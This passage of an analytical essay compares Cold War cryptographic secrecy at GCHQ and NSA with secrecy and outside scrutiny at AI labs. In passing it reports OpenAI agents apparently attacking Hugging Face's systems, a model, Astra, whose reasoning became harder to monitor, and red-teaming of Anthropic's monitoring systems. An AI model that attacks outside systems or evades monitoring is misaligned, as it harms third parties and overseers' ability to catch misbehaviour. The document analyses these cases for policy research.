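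| Unexplained changes to public products breed distrust, even when they help | Outsiders suspect a change that later turns out to have made a model safer | Outsiders accept such changes without an explanation |
| Voluntary review flags few papers and fails as a field grows | Reviewers object to a few percent of papers, and harmful ones come out through people who never joined the scheme | Authors hold back important results at reviewers' request, and nobody else publishes them for years |
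| Personal contact carries hints but not usable results | Competitors hear of a method and still need years to reproduce it | A lab uses a competitor's unpublished method soon after hiring someone who knew it |

Much of this evidence is inside the labs, so outsiders can now test the predictions only in part.

### What outsiders can find without access

The history supports the prediction about rediscovery, with one exception. Merkle, Diffie and Hellman found key exchange without needing anything from GCHQ, but they could not have worked out by thought alone that NSA had asked IBM for a 48-bit key. The exception is differential cryptanalysis, which outsiders took about 16 years to find even though it required only thought and a published cipher. Outsiders can rediscover a result when the problem is public, but they may take a long time, especially if few people are working on it.

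In AI, the copying of GPT-2 fits the prediction, because OpenAI had described the method and the students could afford the computing. For a frontier model, money is as great an obstacle as secrecy. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish a paper's insight from its code and from the trained model's weights, the values it learned in training. Able researchers who have the insight can write the code themselves. The weights matter most to people who can't pay for training. So outsiders might work out a lab's secret safety method and still be unable to try it on a model strong enough to need it.

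Astra is a good test of the part of the prediction about access, because outsiders lack the design details and training records they would need to explain why its reasoning became harder to monitor. If someone outside finds the cause and OpenAI's records later confirm it, the prediction will look too pessimistic. The METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems from inside found new weaknesses, which fits the prediction, but we can't tell from one successful visit whether the same person would have failed from outside.

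### Insiders' opinion of outsiders

The agencies underrated how quickly outsiders would make discoveries. Ellis underrated Diffie and Hellman in 1976, and Inman was probably wrong to tell Congress that none of the academics' ideas was new. But the agencies also overrated how quickly anyone would use the discoveries, and the academics did less damage to intelligence than Inman had feared.

The AI record so far does little to support the prediction. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it said that other researchers could build something similar, and they did. Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, but that shows poor monitoring at OpenAI more than a low opinion of Hugging Face. Labs have also invited outsiders to find what their own staff had missed. GCHQ did this only later, through the Heilbronn Institute.

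The public learned of Ellis's opinion because Bomgardner could draw on internal papers decades later. Comparable evidence from an AI lab would be a dated internal review that dismissed an outside paper. Courts sometimes obtain such documents, so outsiders may not have to wait as long.

### Ideas left on file

GCHQ left public-key cryptography unused mainly because it cost too much in the 1970s, and it apparently never looked for digital signatures because nobody there had asked for them. Campbell reports that by 1999 GCHQ's communications security arm was selling Cloud Cover, an email system based on public keys, which he says owed nothing to the agency's own early discoveries.

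A company with many kinds of customers will probably notice more uses for an idea than an agency that mainly served soldiers and diplomats. A lab is most likely to neglect ideas that no customer would pay for. A method that protects the general public, or helps outsiders check the lab's claims, might also make the product slower, and it could sit unused in the lab's files much as Cocks's note did.

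Outsiders can't yet tell whether this happens, because they don't know what labs have tried and abandoned. METR's team inside Anthropic could ask which safety methods the company has shelved and why, then publish a list with the sensitive details removed. If the list were short and the ideas on it were bad, that would count against the prediction.

Secrecy could matter more in AI safety than it did at GCHQ. Computers in 1973 were too slow for practical use of the method in Cocks's note, and publishing it would not have changed that. But if a lab shelves a safety method for lack of commercial interest, a competitor or a university might be able to use it immediately if it were published.

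### Changes without an explanation

IBM's tables made DES stronger, and outsiders suspected a trapdoor because nobody would explain them. The explanation came 20 years after the design.

Labs have already lost trust by failing to explain a product. British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust after Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card. This supports only the less surprising half of the prediction, since nobody has shown that an unexplained change made Gemini safer. Astra is closer to the DES case. Outsiders can't tell whether it received fewer flags for misbehaviour because it behaved better or because it was harder to monitor, so they have reason to discount the apparent improvement.

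OpenAI has also done the opposite of IBM and NSA by keeping a public list of corrections to Astra's system card. If outsiders mostly accept explained corrections and distrust unexplained ones, the prediction will have held up well.

A late explanation would be less useful in AI than it was for DES. The whole cipher was public, so researchers could test IBM's explanation without trusting IBM. Frontier model weights usually aren't public, so if a lab explains a change years later, people will have to trust the lab again unless an evaluator saw the evidence when the lab made the change.

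### Reviewing papers in a large field

The history supports the first half of the prediction about voluntary review, since two of the 46 papers that NSA had reviewed by 1982 raised a security problem. It gives less support to the second half, that the scheme would break down as the field grew. The procedure was still running in 1996. The clearest failure, the release of Merkle's cipher paper in 1989, happened because one reader objected to secrecy, which could have happened in a field of any size. The claim about growth comes mostly from Wallerstein's report of what NSA feared.

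Review gets harder as a field grows. If a field published 10,000 papers a year and the same share caused concern, reviewers would have to find about 435 of them. A reviewer of AI papers would face a much larger field than NSA did and would often have to guess how a result might combine with work inside a lab.

Nothing in AI yet matches the NSA scheme closely enough to test it. Google DeepMind's review is a condition of employment, so its researchers can't ignore it, whereas the cryptographers could ignore NSA. It also covers only one company's papers. OpenAI's right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to a company checking its auditor's work than to an agency reviewing a field's research. A test would need a body that covers several labs and universities and publishes how many papers it saw and how many it wanted changed. The hardest case for that body would be the AI equivalent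 of NSA's "blockbuster", a result so important that its author would give up a great deal by waiting to publish.

### What people take with them

Diffie left Cheltenham in 1982 with his suspicions more or less confirmed, but he had learned no new mathematics. Academics asked Cocks about the rumours for years and learned nothing they could use. These meetings are weak evidence that secret and open researchers pass each other only hints, because the visitors already had the methods. Schneier told Campbell that he had heard many anecdotes of key ideas in number theory passing between the two groups in both directions. Anecdotes don't prove much, but if even a few are true, the prediction that only hints get through is too strong even for cryptography.

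Secrecy will probably fail between AI labs. A researcher who moves to a competitor may have to keep the old employer's secrets, but can't forget which approaches worked and which failed. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found that secrecy orders clearly reduced citations from organisations more than 500 kilometres from the owner of the older patent, but had no clear effect on closer ones. Perhaps neighbours learn from one another without reading patents, as could happen between OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have their headquarters in San Francisco. But neighbours may also just work on similar problems, and the estimates for nearby organisations are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

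The prediction is more likely to hold between labs and outside safety researchers. Current employees can tell an evaluator that something is worth asking about, but they may lose their jobs if the company thinks they said too much. Two of the people OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 believed they had been dismissed for this reason. Former employees can say more, within the limits of their agreements. But a university or non-profit that hires one gets only what that person remembers, without the models, records and computers needed to check it.
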